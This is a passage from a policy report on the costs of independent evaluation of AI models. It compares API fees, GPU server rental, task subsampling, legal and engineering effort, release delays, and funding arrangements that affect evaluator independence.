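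Running an evaluation through a public API costs far less. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports fees of $166 to $800 for a test of 300 website tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults to repair, costs several hundred dollars, and a related test with images can cost more than $2,200. A month's rent for one B200 server would pay for about 60 of the most expensive website tests or 22 of the image tests.

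The comparison slightly favors the API, because API customers pay only for what they use. An evaluator who needs the B200 server for one day could rent it for $1,632. Renting the server only for as long as it is needed will usually save more than tuning the enclave.

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes a way to choose a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running only those tasks cut the cost of testing one model from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. This works for an average score, but it is risky when a single dangerous answer matters. If only one task brings out that answer, a random fifth of the tasks has an 80 per cent chance of leaving that task out.

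Deeper access can save money too. If a black-box search for a rare answer occupied a B200 server for a week, it would cost about $11,000, and access to log-probabilities could save most of that.

### Lawyers, engineers and delay

Trask and colleagues concluded that computing was no longer the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation. Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code took more effort. They don't report hours or costs, but a rough calculation supports their conclusion. Their trial used one H100, which would cost $3,240 for 30 days at Nebius's rate. A lawyer charging an assumed $500 an hour would bill that much in about six and a half hours.

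The conclusion is less certain for a very large model. The same lawyer would have to work about ten weeks to cost as much as the four B200 servers. The two sides can reuse a contract for the next model, but they have to pay for the computing every time.

Some fixes are easy to apply. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the speed lost in one test by changing a single setting. Finding such fixes takes skill, though, because NVIDIA disables detailed performance measurements inside enclaves to keep them from leaking protected data.

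A mirror takes more work, because engineers have to copy the filters, tools and stored data and keep the copy up to date. If three engineers, each costing their employer $25,000 a month, spent two months building one, the bill would be $150,000, about three times the monthly rent of a B200 server.

Delay could cost the developer more than everything else combined. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million of profit a day, a four-week delay (20 working days) would cost $28 million. But the developer loses this money only if the evaluation holds up the release. To avoid that, the developer can vet the evaluators, sign the contracts and build the environment while the model is still in training. Outsiders can then test a nearly finished version at the same time as the developer's own staff, and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

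### Who pays

Whoever pays for an evaluation can influence it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

| Who pays | Advantage | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has money and suitable hardware | The evaluator may soften its findings to get more work; the developer can ration computing time |
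| The evaluator | Can choose its own tests | It may run too few tests, or come to depend on a few donors |
| The state | Has no need of the developer's business | Ministers can cut the budget or change the priorities |
| A shared facility funded by several developers | No single developer controls the money | The developers may agree on undemanding rules |

An AI company threatens evaluators' independence less by paying for their computers than by paying their wages. An evaluator whose salary comes from elsewhere can keep working after losing access to one company's machines. But paying for the machine still brings some power, since in the double-blind protocol the side that rents the enclave can switch it off. The two sides could avoid this by paying a neutral company in advance to run the enclave for an agreed time.

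Costs are a growing problem for evaluators who fund their own work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites researchers who spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts. Such costs make independent testing unaffordable for many academics and favour private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which share only some of their data. No budget figures were found for METR, AVERI or the government institutes, so it is unclear which of them could afford $200,000 for a month's computing.

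A fixed levy on developers would avoid some of these problems if developers had to pay it regardless of what the evaluators found. An independent body could then choose the evaluators and divide the computing time among them.

### Is a full replica too expensive?

Oxera calls replicas of digital platforms "prohibitively expensive" but gives no figures. In its marketplace example, search rankings interact with advertising auctions, which changes prices and how users react. Privacy law may also require the company to invent realistic customer data for the replica. Investigators often have a deadline, which could pass before the replica is ready. A chatbot has fewer interacting systems to copy, though one with many tools and stored documents is more like a platform.

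If a service ran on 100 B200 servers, a full copy would cost about $4.9 million in computing alone for 30 days. A large developer that already runs 100 such servers could probably afford that, though a small non-profit couldn't. Evaluators need a full-size copy only to test heavy load or how requests are routed, and a single day of those tests would cost about $163,000.

Most other tests need only a partial mirror. A developer that serves its model on three kinds of chip could set aside one server of each kind. If all the servers cost about the same, this would cost 3 per cent as much as a full copy. It could reproduce a fault that affects only one kind of chip, but it would miss faults in routing.

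Servers left idle when demand is low are another source of cheap capacity. Suppose demand on the 100 servers falls at night to what 50 could handle at full load. The developer could keep 60 in service, at about 83 per cent load, and lend the other 40 to evaluators for six hours. That would provide 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 GPU-hours a night, so three nights would equal one server for 30 days. The developer would have to cut those servers off from customers' traffic and data, and it might otherwise have used them for training. Evaluators would have to stop any task still running in the morning.

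A shared government facility would save more by sharing guarded rooms, vetted staff and standard contracts than by sharing computing. Renting one B200 server for a year costs about $596,000 at Nebius's on-demand rate. Divided among ten month-long evaluations, that is nearly $60,000 each, which is more than renting the server only when it is needed. A long contract might be cheaper.

A permanent facility would also have computers when none are available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs, although the company helps AI developers find GPUs to rent. But developers would have to trust the facility with their weights, and one badly configured network there could affect all of them, as Irregular's mistake did.
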